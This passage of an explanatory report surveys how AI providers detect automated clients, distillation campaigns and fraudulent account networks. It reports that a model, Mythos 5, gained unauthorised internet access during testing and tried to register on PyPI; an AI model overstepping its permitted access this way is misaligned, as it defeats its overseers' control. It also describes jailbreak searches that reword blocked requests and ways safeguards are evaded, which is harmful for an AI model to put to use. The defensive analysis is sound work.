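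OpenAI also restricts its strongest security features to selected users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to its advanced security capabilities first, then expand defensive use through the Daybreak Blue programme.

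Providers still need to monitor the users they have approved, because an approved user may later misuse the access and an attacker who takes over a verified account faces fewer safeguards. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters.

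## Telling automated clients from human users

Safety classifiers and probes assess the content of a request, not whether a person or a script sent it. To find that out, a provider has to examine the client, the browser or program that sends the requests. Most methods for doing this come from ordinary websites, whose operators have been trying to keep out bots for more than twenty years.

### Rate limits and network addresses

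The simplest check counts requests, and a common way to do this is the token bucket. These tokens are permits, not the chunks of text that a model processes. Suppose each user has a bucket that holds at most 10 tokens and gains a new one every six seconds. Every request uses one token, and the service rejects or delays any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. A user can therefore send ten questions at once but must then wait six seconds for the next. With a bucket of size B and a refill rate of r tokens per minute, the most anyone can send in t minutes is

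B + r × t

In this example, that is 10 + 10 × 60, or 610 requests in an hour. A script that sends one request a second runs out of requests after about 12 seconds, while a person who reads the answers may never run out.

A rate limit caps how much a script can take from a service but doesn't identify it as a script. It does little against networks of fraudulent accounts, since 20,000 accounts sending 50 requests a day each can send a million in total without any single account looking unusually active. A limit can also restrict people who share a connection. If a service allowed 10 requests a minute per IP address, 200 students sharing a university's address could each send only one question every 20 minutes on average. Counting requests by account avoids this, but it doesn't work for people who chat without logging in.

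A provider can also check an IP address's reputation, including who owns it, whether it belongs to a data centre or a home broadband company, and whether abuse has come from it before. This check assumes that the next visitor from that address will resemble the earlier ones. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* why this can mislead. When a cloud company rents an address to a customer, outsiders can't easily tell who is using it, and a new customer may inherit the previous one's bad reputation.

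Address checks can mistake people for bots, because people who use a virtual private network (VPN) or Tor, a network that hides where its users are connecting from, share addresses with strangers, some of whom may be running bots. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) visited 200 popular websites through both Tor and an ordinary browser, because anecdotal evidence suggested that Tor users got more puzzles and harder ones. Address checks can also miss bots, since an AI agent running on somebody's laptop uses the same home connection as its owner.

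### Fingerprints and invisible challenges

A website can run a script in the visitor's browser that collects details such as plugins, screen resolution and time zone. Each detail is common, but the combination, or fingerprint, may be distinctive enough to recognise the device later. A detector can compare the fingerprint with those of known automation tools, or look for details that contradict one another.

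Fingerprints are less useful against AI agents, because many agents operate ordinary browsers. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, on a purpose-built website. They derived 418 fingerprint features from the visits, but these were of limited use when several agents had the same browser fingerprint.

Some browsers hide or standardise these details so that advertisers can't follow their users from site to site. That can make a privacy-conscious person look suspicious, since a bot operator might hide the same details. The checks are also a privacy problem, because a website can use the same fingerprints to track people.

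An invisible challenge combines several of these signals. The website has the browser run a short program, then uses the results to decide whether to let the visitor continue, usually without asking them to do anything. A widely used example is Turnstile, from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites against attacks and bots. Turnstile shows a checkbox only when something looks suspicious, and Cloudflare found it as effective as a CAPTCHA puzzle. The number of checks rose from 2.14 billion a day in 2023 to 5.35 billion a day in 2025, and Cloudflare acknowledges that more checks mean more chances to frustrate users.

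Cloudflare reported that Turnstile blocked over a million automated attempts to sign up for Cloudflare in one month, with no reported false positives. But someone who can't open an account may leave without complaining, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that Turnstile blocked no real people. Visitors who turn off browser scripts or use old software are most likely to have trouble.

Outside comparisons of bot detection systems are scarce. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five invisible systems, which caught between 33% and 87% of automated agents. Roundtable sells one of the five, so its ranking should be treated with some caution, but the wide range suggests that a website's choice of system matters a great deal. The system's settings matter too, because *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) points out that a website that loads a detection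 script does not necessarily block the bots it finds.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA should be easy for people and hard for software. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the idea as economic, because it adds a cost to every automated sign-up or request. The CAPTCHA system judges visitors by their answer, and often also by how they moved and clicked while giving it.

The best-known comparison of people with bots is the 2023 study by Searles and colleagues. They recruited 1,400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had each solve ten CAPTCHAs. Some participants knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, while others thought they were testing account sign-up forms. The researchers took the bot results in this table from earlier papers rather than running bots themselves.

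| Type of CAPTCHA | People's time | People's accuracy | Software's time | Software's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 s | not available | 5.3 s | 96% |

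By 2023, published software could solve all five types of CAPTCHA, so a correct answer was already poor evidence that a visitor was human. Searles and colleagues concluded that bots can outperform people in both speed and accuracy. This slightly overstates the results for reCAPTCHA's images, where the software's time falls within the human range. The accuracy figures for distorted text also exaggerate the gap, because the researchers measured human accuracy by how often participants agreed with one another and counted differences in capital letters as disagreement. Ignoring capitalization raises agreement to between 73% and 93%.

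The study also found that solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. In a separate part of the study, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, even though they were being paid. The main results probably understate the difficulty for people who struggle most, because they cover only participants who were willing to finish and leave out the 50 longest times for each type of puzzle.

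Blind users can't solve picture CAPTCHAs and need an alternative such as audio. In an older study that Searles and colleagues cite, an audio CAPTCHA took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for distorted text. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) followed more than 3,600 users of Google's reCAPTCHA v2 for 13 months and concluded that websites should stop using it and similar systems.

The software in the 2023 comparison was specialised. General-purpose AI agents did much worse at first. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested them on 20 types of puzzle, and the best agents scored 53.3 percentage points below people. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types. It also put distracting material around the puzzles, made some puzzles harder, and added a trace check, which accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle.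 The table gives the success rates of the three best agents.

| Agent's model | Clean page | Distracting page | Harder puzzles | With trace check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

The trace check covered only eight of the ten types. On those eight, Opus 4.6 scored 88.0% without the check, so almost all of its drop came from how it moved and clicked. A website could therefore catch more bots by checking how visitors move and click than by making the puzzle harder, provided real people pass the same check. The test used simplified rules rather than a commercial detector, and developers have since released much stronger models.

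Reports from September 2026 conflict on how well AI models can solve CAPTCHAs. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 gained unauthorised internet access during testing and tried to register on PyPI, a public index of Python software, but was stumped by the sign-up CAPTCHA. In the account that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the model took so long over one puzzle that the challenge expired. Schneier had also read unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a game of CAPTCHA-like puzzles. Neither case gives a success rate, and a failure on one website does not mean the model would fail on another.

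Even a CAPTCHA that no software could solve would only slow down a determined operator. One person taking 20 seconds per CAPTCHA could solve enough for 20,000 new accounts in about 111 hours, or roughly three working weeks.

### Timing, typing and mouse movement

Behavioural checks measure the pauses between keystrokes, the path of the pointer, the rhythm of scrolling and the time between requests. They classify a client as human or automated by how closely these measurements match typical human behaviour.

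Wang and colleagues found that behaviour distinguished agents from people much better than browser fingerprints did. They had seven agents and 56 university students book a flight, shop online and write in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and the students made 546 in total. Some agents pasted text where a person would type it, jumped to a button without moving the pointer towards it, or scrolled in instant jumps. A classifier trained on such differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected one.

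The comparison favours the new classifier because it was trained on earlier visits by the same seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's product has to work on the whole web without blocking too many customers. The students are also a narrow sample of human users. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that most of the six agents it examined relied more on the keyboard than on the mouse. Many blind people who use screen readers do the same, and dictation software can insert a whole phrase at once, much like pasting. A detector trained on few such users may mistake them for agents.

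Timing alone is less convincing evidence of whether a client is automated. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), the typical gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for AI agents, 0.6 for people and 0.4 for simple scripts. But agents and people spread their requests over similar total times, 44 and 39 seconds, while scripts took only 4. The paper considers these patterns unreliable because they are easy to change.

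With a wider set of signals, all four classifiers correctly identified all 24 human visits in the test, but that is a small sample. A classifier that wrongly flags 10% of human visits would still have about an 8% chance of getting all 24 right. The classifiers' only mistakes were confusing scripts with AI agents, which matters for a website that wants to admit one and block the other.

These studies used shopping and booking pages, not chat windows. People often paste code, emails and whole documents into chatbots, so pasted text is probably a weaker sign of automation in a chat window than on those pages.

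### Web chat and paid API access

OpenAI runs bot checks on ChatGPT even for people who have logged in. A member of its integrity team said in a public discussion that the checks help reserve the company's limited supply of graphics processors for real users and keep free access available, including to people without an account. The team member said that logging in is a useful signal but does not rule out automation. OpenAI monitors how much the checks slow the page and expects most people not to notice them.

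*Cloudflare Turnstile on ChatGPT goes way beyond browser fingerprinting* (Septryana, 2026) reports an outside analysis in which the Turnstile check ran silently with each message and examined the browser, the network connection and the chat page itself. In the public discussion, one paying customer complained of frequent trouble using ChatGPT through a VPN. A single complaint doesn't establish the cause, but a check that uses network addresses would be expected to produce false positives of this kind.

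Most of these methods don't apply to an API. The customer's program sends requests directly to the provider, so there is no web page to run a script or show a puzzle on, and there are no mouse movements to observe. The provider instead identifies each customer by an API key, limits how much they can send and charges for what they use. It can still look for stolen keys or prohibited uses, but because it expects automation, regularly timed requests in the middle of the night are no reason for suspicion.

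Offering an API makes strict checks on the web chat easier to justify, since people with legitimate programs can use the API instead. Some of them still have a reason to run their programs through the web chat, because a chat subscription usually has a fixed price while API charges rise with use.

### Agents that identify themselves

Permitted AI agents undermine an old assumption in bot detection, that a visitor pretending to be a person probably has bad intentions. In *The age of agents*, a 2025 Cloudflare post, Lee distinguishes a crawler, which collects pages for the company that runs it, from an agent that books a flight because a user asked it to. The website's owner may want the booking, so recognising the agent as software doesn't settle whether to let it in.

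Agents are also hard to count. Fortune (2026) notes that detection systems can measure only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern, so the statistics omit agents that browse like people.

One proposal, Web Bot Auth, lets an agent identify itself with a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, wrote the current draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the web address. The signature is valid only for the website the request is meant for, and it should expire soon so that nobody can reuse it for long. The website fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature.

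A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission to be there. A missing signature shows nothing about the sender, since most web requests are unsigned. An operator with a bad reputation can also switch to a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the system for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

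Several large companies already sign their agents' requests or verify the signatures. Lee named ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first group that Cloudflare would classify as signed agents. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a newer ChatGPT browser that runs on OpenAI's servers also signs its requests, and Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel verify them automatically. Amazon's web firewall has verified such signatures since November 2025, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. The working group planned to submit the standard for approval by the end of April 2026, but it was still a draft in September.

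All requests from OpenAI's cloud browser carry the same address, chatgpt.com. A website can therefore tell that a request came from ChatGPT but not which user is behind it, so blocking the address to stop one abusive user also blocks all the others. The lack of user identification is partly intentional. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to an individual could be used to track that person, and they leave authenticating human users out of the standard.

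Somebody also has to decide which signed agents to trust. To join Cloudflare's list of *Verified bots*, an agent must identify itself honestly and behave well, which includes keeping to reasonable request rates and obeying a website's published instructions to crawlers. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that this gives one company control of a widely used list. It adds that the list sets minimum traffic requirements and removes inactive agents, which would favour large operators over a hobbyist with a well-behaved program.

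### Proof of personhood

Another approach is to have people prove that they are human. In a typical proof-of-personhood scheme, an issuer such as a government or company checks once that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then issues one. The holder can then prove to a website that they have it. With suitable cryptography, this proof doesn't reveal the holder's name or allow two websites to link visits by the same person.

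The limit of one credential per person would be the most useful part for a chatbot provider. The provider could then apply rate limits to people instead of accounts, so someone who wanted 20,000 separate allowances would need credentials from 20,000 people. Email addresses and phone numbers don't impose this limit, because one person can obtain many of them.

To rule out duplicates, the issuer usually has to examine identity documents or biometric data such as a face or an iris. *Problems*, a web page about proof of personhood, argues that checks combining an ID with a selfie collect more data than they need, and that AI can now pass them. It also quotes a judgement that strict identity checks are "insufficiently private for many use-cases". Chatbots are a good example, since people ask them about illnesses, debts and legal trouble that they may not want linked to a passport. Cryptography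 can hide the holder's identity from the website, but somebody could still steal or demand the issuer's records, and people can't replace a leaked iris scan as they would a password. People without documents could lose access.

A credential also can't show who is typing. Its holder might lend it to an agent for a good reason or rent it to a bot operator, and the website would receive the same proof either way.

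## Finding networks of accounts that act together

Checks on a single client do little against an operator with thousands of accounts, who can keep each one within its rate limit. The provider has to notice that accounts registered under different names have the same operator.

### Distillation, resale and stolen credentials

AI companies routinely train small models on the answers of their own larger ones, which is legitimate and saves money. A developer running a distillation campaign can train on the answers of another company's model, or have that model write and grade tasks for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Both methods take a great many requests.

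Proxy resellers supply many of the accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which creates demand for accounts that seem to belong to someone else. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), resellers open accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and use stolen API keys. Some also secretly save their customers' conversations and sell the transcripts to AI labs.

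Some resellers' customers are not involved in distillation. One, a China-based app studio, used resold access to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 of these profiles talked to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so no single one revealed the deception.

Stolen credentials are another source of access. Someone who copies a company's API key can send requests as that company, which is billed for them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources, used them to get into accounts on AI services, and altered what those services would do. They then sold access, with instructions for making prohibited material such as sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft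 divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who made the images.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website important to the operation. After the filings became public in January, some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

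Unlike a ban, a lawsuit can reach the people behind the accounts. But Microsoft published its report only weeks after the seizure, so it is poor evidence of whether the group's customers found another seller.

Sign-up checks don't catch a stolen key, because its real owner has already passed them. The provider has to notice a change in how the key is used. In one case in Anthropic's report, criminals used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The sensible response to a stolen key is to cancel it and warn the owner.

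### Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of running distillation campaigns against Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | What led Anthropic to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that pointed to specific researchers |
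| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool and computer use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%.

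Some of the evidence showed that accounts were working together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent traffic in identical patterns and were active at coordinated times, which suggested that someone was spreading one workload among them. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used hundreds of accounts of several types.

Other evidence showed what the accounts were for. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which anyone might send. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Thousands of supposedly unrelated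 customers would be unlikely to upgrade that quickly together, though any one of them might.

Anthropic connected each campaign to a particular lab mainly through IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (information about a request other than its text). It had high confidence in all three attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But outsiders can't check the attributions, because Anthropic's post describes the metadata without including it. None of the three labs appears to have responded publicly to the details. Even when metadata identifies an employee, it doesn't prove who in the company approved the work.

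### Linking accounts as a graph

Anthropic doesn't explain how its tools combine these signals, but a common method is to build a graph. Each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that share an attribute, such as a payment card. Accounts connected directly or through other accounts form a cluster, which the provider can then assess as if it were one customer.

Comparing every account with every other would take too long, since a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. For each attribute, such as a particular payment card, the provider can instead list the accounts that have it. Most cards will have only one account on their list. When a list has several, the provider adds edges between those accounts.

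Shared attributes are not equally informative. Two accounts in the same time zone probably have nothing to do with each other, while two that use the same card probably do. One simple way to allow for this is to give an attribute shared by n of N accounts the weight

w = log₁₀(N / n)

With a million accounts, a time zone shared by 100,000 of them has a weight of 1, a university's IP address shared by 200 has a weight of 3.7, and a card shared by ten has a weight of 5. If the provider requires a total of 5 for an edge, the card is enough by itself, but the university address and time zone together total only 4.7. Adding weights also exaggerates the evidence when attributes are correlated, as these two are, because nearly everyone at one university is in the same time zone.

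In an invented example, 40 API accounts claim to belong to 40 unrelated small businesses. They use four payment cards, ten accounts to a card, and one account from each group of ten has logged in from the same rarely used server. The cards produce 180 edges (45 pairs in each group) and the server produces six. Together, these edges connect all 40 accounts, although fewer than a quarter of the 780 possible pairs have a direct edge.

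| | One account | The cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed owner | One small business | 40 unrelated businesses |
| Requests per day | 60 | 2,400 |
| Requests in 30 days | 1,800 | 72,000 |
| Accounts using one particular prompt structure | 1 of 1 | 38 of 40 |

Sixty requests a day is normal for a small business, and so is reusing one prompt structure, because a program that does one job sends much the same instructions every time. Suppose one in 1,000 legitimate API customers uses this structure. A provider with a million customers would then have about 1,000 innocent accounts that match, so it couldn't reasonably ban an account for matching alone. But this cluster has 38 matches, whereas 40 unrelated accounts would have 0.04 on average and less than a 0.1% chance of having two or more.

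The calculation shows that the accounts are almost certainly related, but not that they have done anything wrong. A company may pay for 40 employees' accounts with a few cards, and a class of students may all send the same exercise. This cluster is suspicious because the accounts falsely claim to be 40 unrelated businesses. If the content of the requests looks like training data, that is also grounds for suspicion.

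A single wrong link can also add thousands of unrelated accounts to a cluster. This could happen if one account in the cluster connected through a popular VPN and the provider treated that address as a strong link. A provider can reduce this risk by requiring several independent links before it adds an account, but it will then miss operators whose accounts share very little.

Whether a link counts against an account also depends on the provider's terms. Anthropic has reason to refuse service to an account with a confirmed connection to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary. But OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). These sales were legal, although US rules blocked access to a few of the newest models.

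### How little each account can do

Anthropic's later figures show how thinly an operator can spread its requests. In a June letter to two US senators, described in the same Taiwanese report, the company accused people linked to Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for over 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic gave more figures in September, when it reported campaigns by seven China-based labs. Dividing the exchanges by the accounts and days gives these rough averages:

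| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, spring | 45 days | over 28.8 million | about 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 282 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, customer requests | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | fewer than 6 |

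These figures are averages, so a few accounts may have been much busier, and some may also have carried other traffic. But a person can easily send 26 messages in a day, and even 860 is unremarkable for a business that uses an API. A limit low enough to stop these campaigns would also stop many paying customers.

The Moonshot traffic would have been especially hard to recognise from its content, because most of it came from real people asking ordinary questions. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. According to the report, DeepSeek did something similar with some of its customers. These users probably never agreed to send anything to Anthropic, and some of their requests contained working passwords or private company documents.

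### Why bans often fall short

Banning accounts one at a time may have little effect on a large network. Anthropic calls the resellers' networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one the company bans. The network of more than 20,000 accounts described in its February post was spread across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms, so no single ban could shut it down.

A network of steady size follows a simple rule:

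active accounts = new accounts per day × average days before a ban

If accounts last 30 days on average, an operator has to open about 667 a day to keep 20,000 running. If the provider finds them in three days on average, the operator has to open about 6,670 a day to keep the same number, and at the old rate the network shrinks to about 2,000. Faster detection therefore helps even though the operator can always open another account. Making new accounts slower or more expensive to open also helps.

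Operators can also keep accounts in reserve. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used two main pools of fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation before it acts, so it can ban all the connected accounts together. But the operator can keep collecting answers during the investigation.

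Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A cluster may therefore reveal the reseller but not the lab paying for the traffic. A provider that named a lab based on shared accounts alone could easily accuse the wrong one.

Banning a reseller's accounts also cuts off its other customers. The network of 20,000 accounts carried other customers' requests alongside the distillation traffic. A smaller relay in the September report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic linked the relay to an account farm it had already banned, because the operators had logged in through the same proxies. Some customers know they are getting around a regional restriction, but others may believe they have bought a legitimate subscription. After a ban, the reseller can move its most valuable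 customers to new accounts.

A lab can avoid the provider's account controls altogether by buying transcripts. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from outside vendors. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It is plausible that the reseller was meant to collect conversations, since it did not offer MiniMax's own models, but the evidence is circumstantial.

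Anthropic has therefore also tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training competing models. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, so transcripts contain less detail for competitors to use, but also less for users who want to check the reasoning.

### Identity checks

Providers care about sign-up because of the rule above. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most often. Programmes like these often offer cheap or free access to people with little track record, so stricter checks may also turn away some of the people the programmes are meant for.

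Some evidence from outside AI suggests that attacking the supply of accounts works. Microsoft and its partner Arkose Labs took action against Storm-1152, a seller of fraudulent accounts, and saw sign-up traffic fall by about 60%. That closely matched the share of sign-ups they later identified as abusive, which suggests that the drop was mostly fraud. However, Microsoft observed the drop immediately after the action, before the seller had time to recover.

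According to Anthropic's September report, its systems can also require identity verification when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or of operating from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only these accounts spares most customers from handing over an ID. It also lets a legitimate user in a suspicious cluster keep their account by passing the check, instead of being banned immediately. But some honest users will refuse, and a reseller could pay real people to pass the check.

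### Sharing indicators between companies

An operator can divide its work among several providers so that each one sees only part of the network. The dating-app studio used Claude for its personas and other companies' models to suggest replies and generate images. Better protection at one company can also move the problem to another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable 5, then gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

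Companies can respond by sharing indicators, which are technical details, such as IP addresses and domain names, that they have linked to an operation. Anthropic shares them with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. According to the Taiwanese report, it also works with OpenAI and Google through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the three founded with Microsoft. Cloud providers matter because they sell access to the same models and may hold payment or login records that the developer never receives.

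OpenAI and Google have also made accusations. OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek employees had used disguised routes to collect answers from American models, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Lawfare reports that Google described one attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. That is far fewer than Anthropic's totals, but Google's figure covers a single attack, so the figures don't show which company has the bigger problem.

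Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that an April 2026 memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to evade detection. The White House planned to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to the security association ASIS International. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry the Chinese labs much.

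In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published more specific advice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They recommend that companies look for accounts that use far more than their subscription suggests, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also want model developers, cloud platforms and services that combine several companies' APIs to compare what they see. An enthusiastic developer might match the first two descriptions, so these signs seem more useful for choosing which accounts to investigate than for deciding which to ban.

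The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is worth less. Someone suspected by mistake wouldn't know their answers had been altered, as with the hidden limit that Anthropic removed from Fable 5. This risk is greater when access is resold, because real people's questions pass through the same accounts as the distillation traffic. The altered answers may not fool distillers either, since they have sophisticated ways of checking the quality of the data they collect, according to the advisory.

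Sharing can spread mistakes as well. If one company wrongly lists an IP address as part of a network, several others may block it, and the person who now uses that address may never learn why. Companies can limit the harm by giving each indicator an expiry date and treating indicators as reasons to investigate, not proof.

### How far to trust the accusations

The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It offers little public evidence for such a strong claim, and some of its dates look wrong. For example, it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes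 to China's AI industry as a whole.

Anthropic also has interests in the dispute, because it competes with the labs it accuses and used the campaigns to argue for US export controls on chips in its February post. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report for China's Global Times that Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology and described distillation as a widely used technique. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper by publication. Tian is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that the labs used fraudulent accounts to do it.

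Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.AI's progress came largely from reinforcement learning, and that a lab can't simply distill the training tasks, the infrastructure to run them or the algorithms that combine them. This is a good reason not to credit distillation with everything the Chinese labs have achieved. However, Anthropic reports that Z.AI also used Claude to write tasks and judge answers, so another company's model can help with parts of reinforcement learning.

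In November 2026, evidence also came from outside the American companies. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) covers a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. The review found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output in training. This supports the claim that distillation is widespread, but a paper that describes using such output doesn't necessarily show that anyone opened a fake account to get it.

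There are also signs that the defences have started to work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. An unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI did not immediately comment, and the source did not say how much of the delay came from account bans and how much from changes in the models' answers.

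## Reviewing patterns over time and acting on accounts

The classifiers and probes that run while a model answers mostly check one conversation at a time, so a user they block can open a new conversation and try again. A provider must keep some record of past conversations to link accounts or notice that one user has been testing its safeguards all week.

A single blocked request is weak evidence of bad intent, since many flags are wrong and even a correct one may come from someone who is only curious. But three hundred from the same user in an afternoon, differing by a few words, suggest that the user is searching for a version the classifier will miss.

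Weak evidence can add up quickly. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are still only about 1 to 50,000. If each request counted as separate evidence, twenty of them would multiply the original odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, and the odds that the account belongs to an attacker would be about 10 to 1.

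One person's requests are rarely independent evidence, since a virologist, for example, may ask many questions about viruses for work. The provider therefore needs to look for a pattern that ordinary work wouldn't produce. Making small changes to a request after every block is a better sign of a jailbreak attempt than returning to the same subject, though legitimate users reword blocked requests too. thezvi quotes people joking about doing this with Fable 5. A few variations are therefore weak evidence, although it is hard to find an innocent explanation for hundreds of them.

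Looking for such patterns across many exchanges or accounts is called batch-level monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recommended it in February 2026. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* argues that better classifiers alone may not stop an automated search that learns from each blocked attempt, but that the search leaves a suspicious pattern in the traffic.

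Batch-level monitoring also makes it safer to tell users about flags. When Anthropic made its hidden limit on Fable 5 visible, it warned that people can probe visible safeguards, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives. A provider that keeps a record of past attempts can notify users of each flag and still catch those who use the notices to look for a way around the safeguard.

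### From a flag to a decision

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company handles serious misuse. Its staff find suspicious activity through their own tools, outside partners and public sources. They investigate it, identify who is responsible if the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve safeguards. They sometimes share the findings with governments or other companies.

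A program can do much of the early work, such as counting an account's flags and grouping flagged requests with similar wording. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole API account. A business that serves thousands of people through one account could therefore receive a warning because of a few of them.

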